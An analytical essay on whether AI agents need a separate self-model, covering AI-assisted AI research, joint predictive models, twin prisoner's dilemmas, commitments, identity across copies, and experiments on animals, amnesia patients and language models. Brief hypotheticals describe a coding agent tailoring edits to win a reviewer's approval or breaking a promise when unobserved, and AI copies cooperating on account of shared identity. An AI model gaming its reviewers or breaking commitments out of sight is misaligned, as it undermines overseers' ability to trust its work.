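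A model's code and documentation don't explain what it learned in training. Researchers can recover some of this with interpretability tools, which let them examine a network's internal activity. Using these tools, researchers gave a better account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 than the model did.

The companies rely partly on simple curves to make predictions. Kaplan notes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Such a forecast is a predictive model of the system being improved, but it is held by the researchers rather than the system, and they can make it without explaining how the network works. It resembles Darzi and colleagues' nine-number formula in this respect.

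Curves help less in choosing between new ideas, so researchers need a lot of compute for experiments. AI has begun to help with these choices. Anthropic tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude did so 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is evidence of good research judgement, which Claude could apply equally well to another company's model.

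Many improvements don't require detailed knowledge of the model being improved. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public data sets and published training recipes from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as compute-efficient, while better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The people who assembled these data sets did not need to know which network would learn from them. The experiments were small and covered only pretraining, so the relative contributions of data and model recipes may be different at the leading companies.

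Tests and people do most of the checking. Unseen text and benchmarks show whether a new model is better, ordinary software tests catch faulty code, and OpenAI's staff judge which results to pursue. AI also does some of the checking. For example, Anthropic's models rated Claude's share of the research. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data, so people outside the company would do some of the checking too.

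### Whether the whole organisation is the self that improves

On the published evidence, no single part of an AI company contains the complete predictive model, but the company as a whole has one in the broad sense, made up of staff knowledge, code, curves, test results and whatever knowledge the AI contains. Whether the company is also an example of recursive self-improvement depends on how much of the improvement loop AI has to carry out.

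Willison (2026) uses the term for AI systems that help train their successors, and AI companies already have such systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* is similarly broad, since the loop it describes can include people. On this view, each generation must speed up work on the next, and METR's estimate suggests that it does.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses a stricter idea of self-improvement, contrasting today's AI with a future system that could design its own successor autonomously. METR found less than that at Anthropic. According to Globaia's summary, the speed-up comes mainly from AI assisting researchers. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers see "signs of life". In Liu and van der Schaar's terms, much of the metacognition is still extrinsic.

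The stricter view is right that the present loop can't show what an autonomous AI would need. If the company counts as the self-improving system, then so does an AI company whose staff wrote all its code by hand. That company used knowledge of its own models and methods to improve them, but this isn't evidence about whether an AI needs a self-model.

Claude's work on the next Claude is self-improvement if both count as versions of one system. Much of the predictive knowledge in this process comes from people, scaling curves and tests, so an AI can take part in recursive improvement without holding the whole self-model. The company still has a predictive model, so the case doesn't show that improvement is possible without one.

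It is unknown whether Claude's knowledge of itself contributes anything, because nobody has published a comparison in which a company removed this knowledge and kept everything else the same. Anthropic could approximate one by asking Claude and an equally capable model from another company to improve the same version of Claude, with the same code, records and computing budget. If the two did equally well, being the system under improvement would give Claude no advantage. Claude would need to do better across many such trials before self-knowledge became a likely explanation, since it might also just be more familiar with Anthropic's tools.

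A fully autonomous successor to this loop would have to make the predictions and judgements that people now make. It could consult the same curves, records and tests that the staff use, and run experiments where those were not enough, so it would not necessarily have to store those predictions and judgements in its weights.

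## Whether dealing with other agents needs a separate model of oneself

The evidence so far concerns agents that predict how their own code will run, which tasks they can do, or how an edit will turn out. An agent that deals with others must also predict what they will do, which depends partly on what they expect of it. Suppose the coding agent wants to know whether a reviewer will approve an edit to security code. That depends on how closely the reviewer reads the edit, which depends on how reliable the reviewer thinks the agent is. If the reviewer suspects that the agent tailors its edits to win approval, the agent has to allow for that suspicion as well.

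The forum post *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* gives an example from chess. A player leaves a piece undefended, and the opponent fails to notice. The player leaves the piece there for another turn and moves quickly, because a long pause would suggest there was something to think about. To decide how long to pause, the player needs a model of the opponent that includes the opponent's model of the player. The post argues that any intelligent system that competes or cooperates with others comes under pressure to represent itself in this way. But this representation is part of the model of the opponent, so it need not be a separate model.

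### One model for the agent and everyone else

The most developed case for a joint model is *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google published in November 2025. Each agent considers many possible "universes", which are programs that generate both the agent's own actions and everything it observes, including what other agents do. The agent gives each universe a probability and updates these probabilities after its own actions as well as its observations.

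The agent's actions are therefore evidence about the world. Suppose the coding agent is unsure whether the reviewer runs on the same language model as it does. If the two keep making the same unusual choices, the agent becomes more confident that they share a model. It can then use what it would do in a new situation to predict what the reviewer will do.

Self-AIXI, in contrast, learns about itself only from its actions and about its environment only from its observations. Meulemans and colleagues call such beliefs decoupled. They measure how far an agent's beliefs about itself and its environment are linked in a given universe:

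S = log₂ [ w(agent and environment together) / (w(agent) × w(environment)) ]

Here w is the probability the agent starts with. Suppose the agent and the reviewer are each equally likely to be strict or lenient, and the agent is certain that they are alike. The probability that both are strict is then 1/2, twice the 1/4 given by multiplying the separate probabilities, so S is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If S is zero for every universe, the agent behaves as it would with separate models. A joint model makes a difference only if the agent thinks its own policy is related to something in its surroundings.

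Separating the two models can make predictions less accurate. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a joint model's prediction error, averaged over universes weighted by their starting probabilities, is never larger than that of the separate models obtained by splitting it. But the joint model may do worse in a particular universe, such as one where others resemble the agent less than it expected.

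They also argue that agents should expect other agents to resemble them somewhat. A universe with two copies of a million-bit program takes little more than a million bits to describe, while one with two unrelated programs of that length takes about two million. An agent that considers simpler universes more probable will therefore consider the one with copies more likely. In practice, AI systems often resemble each other because many share a base model, and unrelated systems may arrive at similar solutions to the same problem.

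### Predicting someone who is predicting you

The agent's predictions are certain to converge on the truth if it gives the true universe a probability above zero from the start. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth, and it is hard to meet when two such agents interact. Suppose each agent has a list of policies that the other might follow and works out its own best policy from that list. Agent 1's best policy may be missing from agent 2's list. Adding it changes agent 2's expectations and therefore agent 2's best policy, which may now be missing from agent 1's list. To meet the condition, the lists have to include the policies of agents that use those same lists.

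Reflective oracles, the hypothetical devices that address the circularity in Self-AIXI, also solve this problem in theory. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then do the opposite of what the answer implies. Any fixed answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers yes with probability one half. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case either answer is allowed.

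Meulemans and colleagues extend reflective oracles to agents that are part of the world they model. They also construct an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which gives the predictions of an ideal predictor whose hypotheses include agents that consult it. The inductor requires all agents to start with the same probabilities and doesn't let them plan over an unlimited future.

With either device, the agents' predictions of themselves and one another become consistent. Meulemans and colleagues call this "infinite-order theory of mind", where theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe and want. The agents consult a prediction that is already consistent at every level, so they don't have to work through "she thinks that I think that she thinks" one level at a time. A neural network trained on interactions between agents also predicts without simulating each level,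 but its prediction can be wrong. Reasoning explicitly through a few levels may then help because it adds computation, even though it adds no new information.

Self-prediction plays a smaller part in this theory than its name suggests. The ideal agent predicts its own actions, but when it plans, it ignores these predictions and looks for the best available policy. Only agents that plan a limited number of steps ahead use the self-model, to estimate what they will do beyond those steps. The ideal agent treats its own actions as evidence about other agents, and this changes how it behaves towards them.

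### The twin prisoner's dilemma

This difference matters most when an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Each player cooperates or defects without seeing the other's choice. The table shows the agent's payoff.

| | The copy cooperates | The copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| The agent defects | 5 | 1 |

Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability *p* that the copy will make the same choice it does. If it cooperates, it gets 3 with probability *p* and otherwise nothing, an average of 3*p*. If it defects, it gets 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 5, an average of 5 − 4*p*. Cooperating is better when 3*p* > 5 − 4*p*, or when *p* > 5/7 (about 0.71). At *p* = 0.9, cooperating gets it 2.7 on average and defecting 1.4.

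An agent that treats the copy's choice as independent of its own always defects. If the copy cooperates with probability *q* whatever the agent does, cooperating yields 3*q* and defecting yields 1 + 4*q*, which is always more. Two agents that reason this way get 1 each, whereas two that recognise how similar they are cooperate and get 3 each.

Meulemans and colleagues also consider copies that don't know they are copies. They use payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which raise the threshold for *p* to 3/4. The two agents play repeatedly, but each cares only about the current round. Each starts with a probability α that the other is a copy, and otherwise assumes the other's policy is drawn at random. If α is small, both defect at first. Each time they make the same choice, they raise their probability that the other is a copy, and once it exceeds one half, both cooperate from then on.

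Suppose that one policy in a thousand always defects against a defector, and that in each round, half of the other policies that have not yet cooperated do so. Agents with α = 1 per cent defect for seven rounds and cooperate from then on. Agents with α = 0.05 per cent defect forever, because however many rounds they both defect, they still consider it more likely that they are two separate agents that both happen to defect.

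Whether two identical agents cooperate may therefore depend on their initial beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues justify a large α on the grounds that a universe with copies of an agent has a short description. Bennett (2026), in *No Selves, No Consciousness*, objects to this kind of prior because a description's length depends on the language it is written in. Changing the language could move α across the threshold.

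#### Embedded equilibria

Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing policy while the others keep theirs. Mutual cooperation in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma is not a Nash equilibrium, because either player would gain by defecting. Meulemans and colleagues define an embedded equilibrium, in which no player expects to do better by changing policy, allowing for the possibility that similar players would change too. Mutual cooperation between twins meets this definition.

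In an embedded equilibrium, all players agree on how their policies are linked. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each player has its own beliefs about the links, and these only have to fit what actually happens. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, in repeated games, ideal agents with a grain of truth get as close as desired to a subjective embedded equilibrium. They prove a similar result for more general environments, where agents see different things and have to learn what earns a reward.

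The subjective version rules out very little in these general environments. Any combination of deterministic policies is an equilibrium for some set of beliefs. For instance, the coding agent may never touch security code because it is convinced that the reviewer would ban it for trying. The reviewer may have come to trust it long ago, but because the agent never tries, it can keep this false belief while correctly predicting everything that happens.

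### Whether a choice can be evidence and also a reason

Meulemans and colleagues base their agents on evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news to receive. Causal decision theory instead recommends the action with the best effects. A causal decision theorist objects that the agent should defect, because its choice has no effect on the copy's and defecting earns it more either way. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the copy cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the copy defects. On this view, the evidential agent is wrong to treat cooperating as a way to bring about a good outcome when it is only a sign of one.

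*Why Is Anything Conscious?* (Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica, 2024) gives an absurd example of this mistake. Bob has only ever seen Alice wear a raincoat when it was raining, so when he wants rain, he forces her to put on her raincoat.

Bob could avoid the mistake by distinguishing raincoats that Alice chose to wear from raincoats that he made her wear, since only the first kind correlate with rain. The same precaution doesn't remove the link between the twins, because the copy deliberates in the same way as the agent and their deliberate choices still match. A causal decision theorist can accept that the choices will match and still deny that this is a reason to cooperate. Causal decision theorists and their opponents could use the same joint model, so their dispute is irrelevant to whether the self-model has to be separate.

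Cooperation also does not prove that an agent has a joint model. Meulemans and colleagues show that an agent with separate models can learn to cooperate with its twin if one of its hypotheses is that the environment copies whatever it does. This belief is false, because the twin chooses at the same time. If the twins tossed coins to decide, an agent that believed in copying would expect the other's choice to match its own coin toss, while one that believed in similarity would expect the other to toss its own coin.

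### From ideal agents to real ones

No real agent can carry out the calculations this theory requires. Meulemans and colleagues point out that language-model agents still resemble their ideal agents in that a single network predicts a stream containing both the agent's actions and its observations. A joint model is therefore a natural design for such agents, but the network may not have learned how its own choices relate to those of others.

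Copies of a language model are also rarely perfect twins, because they have different instructions and histories and usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose two copies each cooperate 90 per cent of the time, choose independently, and know this. One copy's choice is then no evidence of what the other will do. Cooperating yields 2.7 on average and defecting yields 4.6, so an evidential agent would defect.

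An agent that knows its own policy exactly, including the role of chance, learns nothing about its twin from its own choice, so better self-knowledge could remove the reason to cooperate. Some decision theories avoid this by having the agent choose a whole policy for itself and all its copies, so that always cooperating yields 3 and always defecting yields 1. Meulemans and colleagues set these theories aside because they are hard to formalise for a series of decisions.

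### Agents that read each other's code

Agents that can read each other's source code don't have to estimate how similar they are. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program, and each program can read the other before it chooses. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player could submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. A player who switched to any other program would face defection and get at most 1. Tennenholtz called such an outcome a program equilibrium. A causal decision theorist can accept it, because a player's choice of program affects what the other program does.

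The program needs its own text for the comparison, which it can obtain the way a quine does. It doesn't have to predict anything about itself. But an extra space in one of the texts would end the cooperation.

In 2014, Barasz and colleagues described a sturdier program, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two such programs cooperate even if their code differs. The proof uses Löb's theorem, which also prevents a program from proving its successors trustworthy. If there were a proof that both programs cooperate, both would find it and cooperate. The programs can prove this conditional claim, so by Löb's theorem they can also prove that both cooperate.

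This approach suits short programs. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of weights, so a proof about its choice would be much harder to find. Each agent would also have to check that the other is running the code it shows. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe need no access to code, because they infer similarity from behaviour. A 2024 proposal by Oesterheld and colleagues falls between these two approaches, giving the agents a single number that measures how similar they are.

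### The case for an explicit social self

Several researchers think that predicting everything together is not enough. Subagdja, Tay and Tan (2020) argue in *Who Am I?* that an agent that lives among people has to represent itself as an individual. They note that most earlier self-monitoring software models its own processing to improve its performance, but not its identity or relationships.

Subagdja and colleagues' agent keeps a record of everything it is attending to. The entry for each person or agent covers identity, surroundings and abilities, state of mind, memories, and relationships. The agent's entry for itself has the same format, with a tag that marks it as "oneself". The agent can appear in its own record as the one who sees a box, or as part of someone else's state of mind, as in "she believes that I see the box". Subagdja and colleagues call the first subjective self-awareness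 and the second objective self-awareness.

Eunice, a chatbot that leads mental exercises for people with dementia or similar difficulties, uses this design. In one conversation, Eunice brought up a ban on personal mobility devices, and the user refused to discuss it. The record showed that the two no longer shared a topic and that the user disliked the one Eunice had chosen. Eunice apologised and asked about the user's family instead. In a word game, after a long silence from the user, Eunice gave a clue and added that it could not remember very well either. This remark was meant to keep the user engaged, so it is not evidence that Eunice monitors its own memory.

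These conversations only illustrate the design. Subagdja and colleagues did not test Eunice in a user study or compare it with a version that had no entry for itself, and the part of the program that manages the therapy controlled most of Eunice's responses. The design also resembles a joint model in that the agent represents itself in the same way as everyone else, apart from the tag.

An explicit record of who thinks what also grows quickly. In a group of 20, an agent has to track the other 19 members' views of it. Also tracking what each of those 19 thinks each of the other 18 thinks of the agent adds 342 more views. In *Beyond Autonomy*, an earlier outline of the idea, Subagdja and Tan (2019) called this growth an unsolved problem and admitted that their categories were intuitive and rather vague.

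#### Where people's knowledge of themselves comes from

The entry for surroundings and abilities draws on the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who distinguished five kinds of self-knowledge in 1988. The ecological self is the self in its physical surroundings, and the interpersonal self is the self in face-to-face contact with others. The extended self has a remembered past and an expected future. The private self has experiences that nobody else shares, and the conceptual self is a person's beliefs about their own traits and roles.

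Neisser thought infants perceive the ecological and interpersonal selves directly, before they have any concept of themselves. A baby who exchanges smiles with her mother is already responding to how her mother responds to her. On this view, dealing with others can start without an explicit self-model. Promises and roles, however, draw on the extended and conceptual selves, which require memory and language.

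The philosopher George Herbert Mead argued in the early twentieth century that people acquire a self by taking up other people's attitudes towards them. In time they learn to see themselves as anyone in their group would, a viewpoint Mead called the "generalized other". Martin Edwardes similarly argues in *The Origins of Self* (2019) that a person's self-model is a response to what other people say about them. On his account, awareness of others evolved first, and self-awareness followed when humans began to share their models of one another.

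If Mead and Edwardes are right about people, the social self comes from modelling others and needs no separate faculty. It can still contain information that an agent would not have found alone. The coding agent might learn that it mishandles time zones only because three reviewers complain, and it could then look for the cause. Reviewers can be wrong, so the agent should check their complaints against tests.

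#### Bennett's hierarchy of selves

Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica divide the self into levels. A first-order self lets an organism, such as a mammal or an insect, distinguish the effects of its own actions from other events. A second-order self is the organism's prediction of how another organism predicts it. A predator can use this to anticipate how its prey will react to its movements. A third-order self is the organism's prediction of how the other organism sees that second-order self.

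Bennett argues that predicting oneself is not enough for three abilities: telling one's own actions from events one merely observes, making oneself understood, and binding one's future self. He gives a theorem for each and tests the last two in simulations.

In the communication simulation, a speaker sends a symbol to a listener who may decode it differently from the listener the speaker trained with. A speaker who assumed the decoding was unchanged conveyed the symbol correctly 18.5 per cent of the time. A speaker who first sent two well-chosen test signals and observed how the listener decoded them succeeded 92.6 per cent of the time, close to the 96.1 per cent for a speaker who knew the decoding from the start.

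In the simulation of trust, a partner decides whether to rely on a system that could profit by exploiting the partner. The partner reasons backwards, expecting the system to exploit the trust if it will be free to do so later. A promise the system can make without giving anything up doesn't change this, and with such promises the partner never trusted the system. When the system could give up some of its payoff to remove its own option to exploit, the partner trusted it 44.2 per cent of the time if they would interact once and 95 per cent if they would interact five times. The amount it had to give up was the same in both cases, but the benefit of cooperation grew with the number of interactions. Promises could produce trust if some systems were honest by nature, because a promise was then evidence of honesty.

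These results show that an agent needs to learn about its listener and needs a visible way to bind itself, but they don't show that it needs a separate self-model. In the theorem about communication, a hidden listener either takes a signal literally or reverses it. The speaker succeeds every time if it reverses its message whenever the test signal comes back reversed. This rule requires one bit of information about the listener. Bennett counts any speaker that uses the reply this way as having a second-order self, so much of the result follows from the definition.

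A joint model can also distinguish actions from observations. In the theory by Meulemans and colleagues, the history alternates between the agent's actions and its observations, so the position of each entry shows which it is. Bennett accepts that a joint model could implement the nested selves. He still objects that others must be able to check that the agent is bound, and that predicting oneself gives them no public evidence of this. That is a fair point about commitments, but a lock or a contract can provide the evidence without adding anything to the agent's self-model.

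### How others see the agent

Suppose the coding agent fixes 90 per cent of the security bugs it attempts, but the reviewer believes the figure is 60 per cent. The agent needs the first number to predict whether an edit will work, and the second to predict whether the reviewer will check the edit line by line. It can learn the second number only from what the reviewer says and does, not from its own code or test scores.

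A good joint model therefore already includes the agent's reputation, which a private self-model lacks. If it left out the reviewer's opinion of the agent, it would predict the reviewer badly.

A separate component is not necessary either, since Nayebi's result on modularity requires an agent to keep useful distinctions in memory but not to store them in separate places. Separate storage may still be convenient when the agent needs to update one estimate but not another. If a new test shows that the agent now fixes 95 per cent of the bugs, it should update its estimate of its own ability immediately, but change its record of the reviewer's estimate only when the reviewer learns the result.

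Training needs more care, because an agent that has only worked alone on bugs has had no reason to learn how others see it. It needs experience with partners who treat it differently depending on its reputation, and it sometimes has to test whether its reputation has changed. Ordinary training to predict or work with such partners could provide this experience, without exercises aimed at the self-model.

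### Roles and commitments

Version 12 of the coding agent promised the reviewer that it would leave a module alone. Nobody could discover this promise by reading the agent's code or predicting its behaviour, because it is a fact about the past. The ideal agents in the joint-model theory remember their entire history, so they would know about the promise. A real agent that restarts with an empty memory would not, unless someone wrote it down. The same is true of a role, such as permission to approve other agents' edits. A joint model can include these facts, but for most real agents they are additional information.

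A promise also differs from a prediction. Version 12 has still promised not to edit the module even if it predicts a 30 per cent chance that it will. An agent that treated this prediction as settled could use it as an excuse to break its word. To keep the promise, the agent has to let the promise affect which action it chooses, which lowers the chance that it will edit the module. A joint model can predict that a broken promise will annoy the reviewer, and this may be enough to make the agent keep its promise, though it may not be if nobody would notice.

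The reviewer must in turn decide whether to rely on the agent's promise. Suppose relying on it saves the reviewer one hour of checking, but a forbidden edit would take four hours to repair. Relying on the promise then saves time on average only if the chance that the agent keeps its word is above 75 per cent. If the reviewer puts that chance at 60 per cent, the agent's private certainty about its own good intentions doesn't help it. With a file permission that blocks edits to the module, the reviewer wouldn't need to rely on the promise, whatever the agent knows about itself.

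A separate component is therefore most useful for commitments, as a record that others can read and the agent can't secretly change. Yang's design already assigns identity and permissions to signed files outside the language model. Such a record isn't logically necessary, since people keep many promises from memory alone. But when agents restart, change versions and work with strangers, it is much more dependable than a belief in a network's weights. The agent may also need training to consult the record and act on it, because a model can predict what a promise-keeper would do and still not keep its own promises.

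The record still doesn't determine whether version 12's promise binds version 13. The reviewer may expect version 13 to keep the promise, and a joint model can represent that expectation. Whether version 13 should keep it depends on a convention about which versions inherit commitments, and the people and agents involved have to agree on that convention.

### Which copies count as the agent

The question of which copies are "me" combines three questions. An agent may need to know which one of several systems it controls, and which systems will behave as it does. It may also have to decide which systems' survival or success to treat as its own.

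An agent can use a joint model to answer the question about control, because the model records the agent's actions separately from everything else. Twins in identical situations may be unable to tell which one they are, but they don't need to, since the same choice is right for both. They need to know once their situations differ, for example when only one is about to restart and must save its notes. A single piece of self-locating information is then enough, like the "oneself" tag in Subagdja and colleagues' design.

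A joint model also covers how similarly agents behave. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, this similarity is the probability *p* that both agents make the same choice. The agent can estimate *p* from shared weights, similar instructions or a history of matching choices. It could do the same for two other agents that were copies of each other, so the estimate doesn't require a separate model of itself.

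An agent's goals determine whose success counts. Suppose the agent values its copy's payoff as much as its own. If the copy cooperates, the two get 6 in total when the agent cooperates and 5 when it defects. If the copy defects, the totals are 5 and 2. The agent should therefore cooperate whatever the copy does, even if their choices are unrelated. An agent that values only its own payoff should base its choice on *p* instead, if it accepts evidential reasoning. Two agents with the same predictions can therefore act differently because one includes its copy in what it counts as "me" and the other does not.

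Proposals conflict on where to draw the boundary of an individual AI system. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) lists work that identifies a system with the model, with a persona (a character the model takes on) or with a running instance. It also notes that two systems can share a functional self and still be separate candidates for moral concern, so being alike does not make them one individual.

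Hao and Ho's experiment shows that training can change what a language model counts as itself, even when the facts it is given stay the same. They told models that another deployment had the same weights, context, goal and preferences as they did, and asked whether that deployment was them. Before any training on identity, the models answered yes less than 1 per cent of the time. After training to identify with their weights, their goal or their preferences, they answered yes in 70, 80 and 83 per cent of responses respectively. Models trained to identify with a single running instance never answered yes.

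All the models had the same description of the other deployment, so predicting that deployment better would not have shown them which answer was right. A joint model can predict what follows from each way of drawing the boundary, including how other agents will react. But to adopt one of those boundaries, an agent also needs a goal that specifies whose success counts, training that instils an answer, or a rule that others expect it to follow.

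## Experiments on social identity in people, animals and AI agents

A joint model could in principle cover an agent's reputation, its commitments and its similarity to its copies, but whether real minds work this way is an empirical question. If social identity needs its own model, some people or animals might lose their social identity and keep the rest of their self-knowledge, or the reverse. Researchers can test artificial agents more directly by changing what an agent knows about itself or its partner and watching how it behaves.

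### Chimpanzees that grew up alone

In 1970, the American psychologist Gordon Gallup put a mirror in front of the cages of four wild-born chimpanzees. After ten days, his team anaesthetised them and dabbed red dye above one eyebrow and behind one ear, where they could see it only in the mirror. Once awake, the chimpanzees paid attention to the marks. In work from 1971, which Shmuely (2026) recounts in *Simian Selves*, Gallup and his colleagues tried the test on captive-born chimpanzees raised alone from soon after birth. These animals showed no sign of recognising themselves, unlike captive chimpanzees that had lived with others. Shmuely concludes that self-awareness depends on early social experience, which fits Mead's view of how people acquire a self.

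But a failed mirror test is weak evidence that an animal has no self. According to *Comparing the Performances of Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and Gorillas*, only a quarter to a third of the nonhuman animals tested pass on average. If the pass rate is one third, four animals would all fail about 20 per cent of the time, so a small group of isolated chimpanzees could fail by chance. People fail too. *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test* mentions a study in rural Kenya in which only two of 82 children passed, perhaps because of their culture or because they had seen few mirrors.

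It is also unclear what the isolated chimpanzees lacked, because growing up alone deprives an ape of play and stimulation as well as of other apes' attitudes towards it. Gorillas usually fail the test, but Shmuely describes two that seemed to recognise themselves. Koko grew up among people who taught her signs, and Xebo lived with other gorillas in Barcelona Zoo. The researchers who studied Xebo credited his well-being and stimulating surroundings.

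Self-recognition may not depend on social understanding. *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror* describes monkeys that failed the mark test but used mirrors to groom the implants on their heads and inspect parts of their bodies they could not otherwise see. The paper argues that animals learn to recognise themselves by noticing that the reflection moves when they do. The humanoid robot described earlier finds its own body in a camera image in a similar way, and it had no social upbringing.

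The mark test measures self-locating knowledge, which is whether an animal knows that the body in the mirror is its own. It doesn't measure whether the animal knows how others see it. The 1971 result suggests that chimpanzees may need company to acquire this kind of self-knowledge, but not that they keep a separate model of their social identity.

### People who know their character but not their past

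Patients with amnesia provide better evidence that self-knowledge has parts. *Sameness and the self* describes D.B., a 79-year-old man whose brain was deprived of oxygen during a cardiac arrest. Afterward, he could not recall anything he had ever done or experienced. Psychologists twice asked him how well a list of personality traits described him. His answers were consistent and agreed with his daughter's ratings of him, and he did as well as healthy people his age.

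Another patient, K.C., lost the ability to relive events from his life after a motorcycle accident in 1981. *Memory as Social Glue* reports that the accident also changed him from an extroverted thrill-seeker into someone reserved and rather tranquil, though he remained polite and friendly. K.C. could still update his knowledge of his own traits. K.R., a patient with Alzheimer's disease, could not update hers as dementia changed her. *Klein and Loftus's model of trait self-knowledge* attributes the difference to semantic memory, the store of general facts, which K.C. had largely kept and K.R. had not, but says other explanations are possible.

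These cases also bear on self-improvement, because an agent that edits itself is in K.C.'s position after every edit: its old description of itself may no longer apply. K.C.'s case shows that a mind can revise such a description without remembering the events that made the revision necessary. *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* reviews similar cases and offers other interpretations. As its title indicates, it favours the idea that patients work out answers about themselves by introspection, in which case they might not need a stored description at all.

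None of these tests isolates the social self. D.B. and his daughter agreed about his character, so his ratings could have reflected either his own view of himself or his idea of how she saw him. A test could separate the two only where they differ. For example, a researcher could ask a patient whose personality has changed how an old friend who doesn't know about the change would describe him. Commitments are a clearer case, because a man who can't recall anything he has done can't recall making a promise, even if he knows he is reliable. In this respect he resembles a coding agent that restarts with the same weights and an empty memory.

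### What brain scans add

Brain imaging can show whether the same regions are active when people think about themselves and about others. Volunteers in a scanner judge whether a personality trait describes them, or whether it describes someone else. *Cortical Midline Structures and Autobiographical-Self Processes* is a meta-analysis of 31 such studies. Across the studies, the other person ranged from George W. Bush to a classmate, parent, friend or romantic partner. This choice matters because people know much more about themselves than about a former president, so a difference in brain activity might reflect how much they know about the person rather than whether that person is themselves.

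*Decomposing Cognitive Processes in the mPFC during Self-Thinking* compares patterns of activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, when people judge themselves, judge another person, introspect, and remember their own lives. Each of the last three tasks accounted for some of the activity during self-judgement, and each task's contribution was partly unique and partly shared with the others. Thinking about oneself therefore seems to draw on some of the same processes as thinking about others, along with processes that matter less for judging other people.

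These human findings have limited implications for machines. D.B.'s case proves that a mind can know its own character without a record of its past, so an AI system could presumably do the same. His case doesn't show that an AI system has to store the two kinds of knowledge separately. Brain damage reveals how evolution happened to arrange the human brain, and a neural network could hold both kinds in the same weights. Overlap in a brain scan doesn't prove a joint model either, because one region can carry out several computations. Neither method shows that self-knowledge contains information that an outside observer couldn't get, since D.B.'s daughter could describe his character as well as he could.

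### Agents that understand others through themselves

With artificial agents, researchers can decide what a self-model contains and what it is used for. In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) built game-playing agents that use their own decision-making network to infer another player's goal. The network takes the state of the game and a goal, and returns an action. The agent runs it on the other player's situation and adjusts the goal until the network is most likely to choose the moves that player made. For instance, if the other player walks past blue coins to reach red ones, the goal that fits best is "collect red".

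These agents did better than agents that treated the other player as just another part of the environment, which shows the value of an explicit model of the other player. The agent uses one network both to choose its own moves and to interpret other players' moves, so it has no separate model of its social identity. Using the same network also means the method works only if others pursue a given goal in much the same way as the agent would. Research on inferring intentions continues, for example in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

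#### A model of one's own attention

Some agents have an explicit self-model of a narrower kind. In a neural network, attention determines how much weight each part of the input gets. An attention schema is a simplified model of this attention that describes and predicts what the network attends to. According to a theory from neuroscience, the brain has such a schema, and people also use it to judge what others are attending to. In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023) tested several ways of giving a schema to agents that learn together. In their preliminary results, agents did best when the schema helped control their attention from one moment to the next.

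*Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that networks with an attention schema were more accurate than networks without one at classifying what other agents were attending to. Their own attention was also easier for other agents to classify. Pairs of agents that had to predict each other to paint a scene together did better with a schema. The schema helped only on tasks that involve judging or predicting another agent's attention, so the advantage was not a general benefit of having a more elaborate network.

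Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a separate self-model in a social task. A network without a schema still has the attention that the schema describes, so the schema adds no new facts about the outside world. It makes the network represent its own attention, and this helped. The result supports the idea that a self-model may be worth training separately, even when the network in some sense already has the information. It also shows that a system that models itself may become easier for others to predict, a benefit that theories of prediction tend to overlook. But attention is a small part of a self, and the schema contains nothing about reputation, promises or copies.

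### Language models that play against "themselves"

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested whether language models cooperate more when they believe they are dealing with themselves. They used a public-goods game. In each of 20 rounds, two players receive 10 points each and choose how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows by 60 per cent, and the players share it equally. A player who contributes one point gets back only 0.8, so each does better by keeping everything. But if both contribute everything, each gets 16 points per round, compared with 10 if both keep everything.

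GPT-4o played against Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played against Qwen3. In half of the games, the instructions described the opponent as "another AI agent". In the other half, they falsely gave the model's own name, so that GPT-4o read that it would play with GPT-4o. The instructions also told each model to seek the common good, to maximise its own points, or neither. Each combination ran for 100 games. In Study 2, Long and Teplica reworded the instructions, no longer asked the models for their reasoning, and stopped reminding them in every round who the opponent was. The table shows how many more points per round a model contributed, on average, when it read its own name:

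| Model | Both seek the common good, Study 1 | Both seek the common good, Study 2 | Both maximise own points, Study 1 | Both maximise own points, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | −0.1 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

In Study 1, the name made selfish models more generous and public-spirited models less generous. Long and Teplica consider the two studies' results broadly similar, but most of the differences in Study 2 were much smaller, and some reversed. The effect of the name evidently depends a lot on the wording around it.

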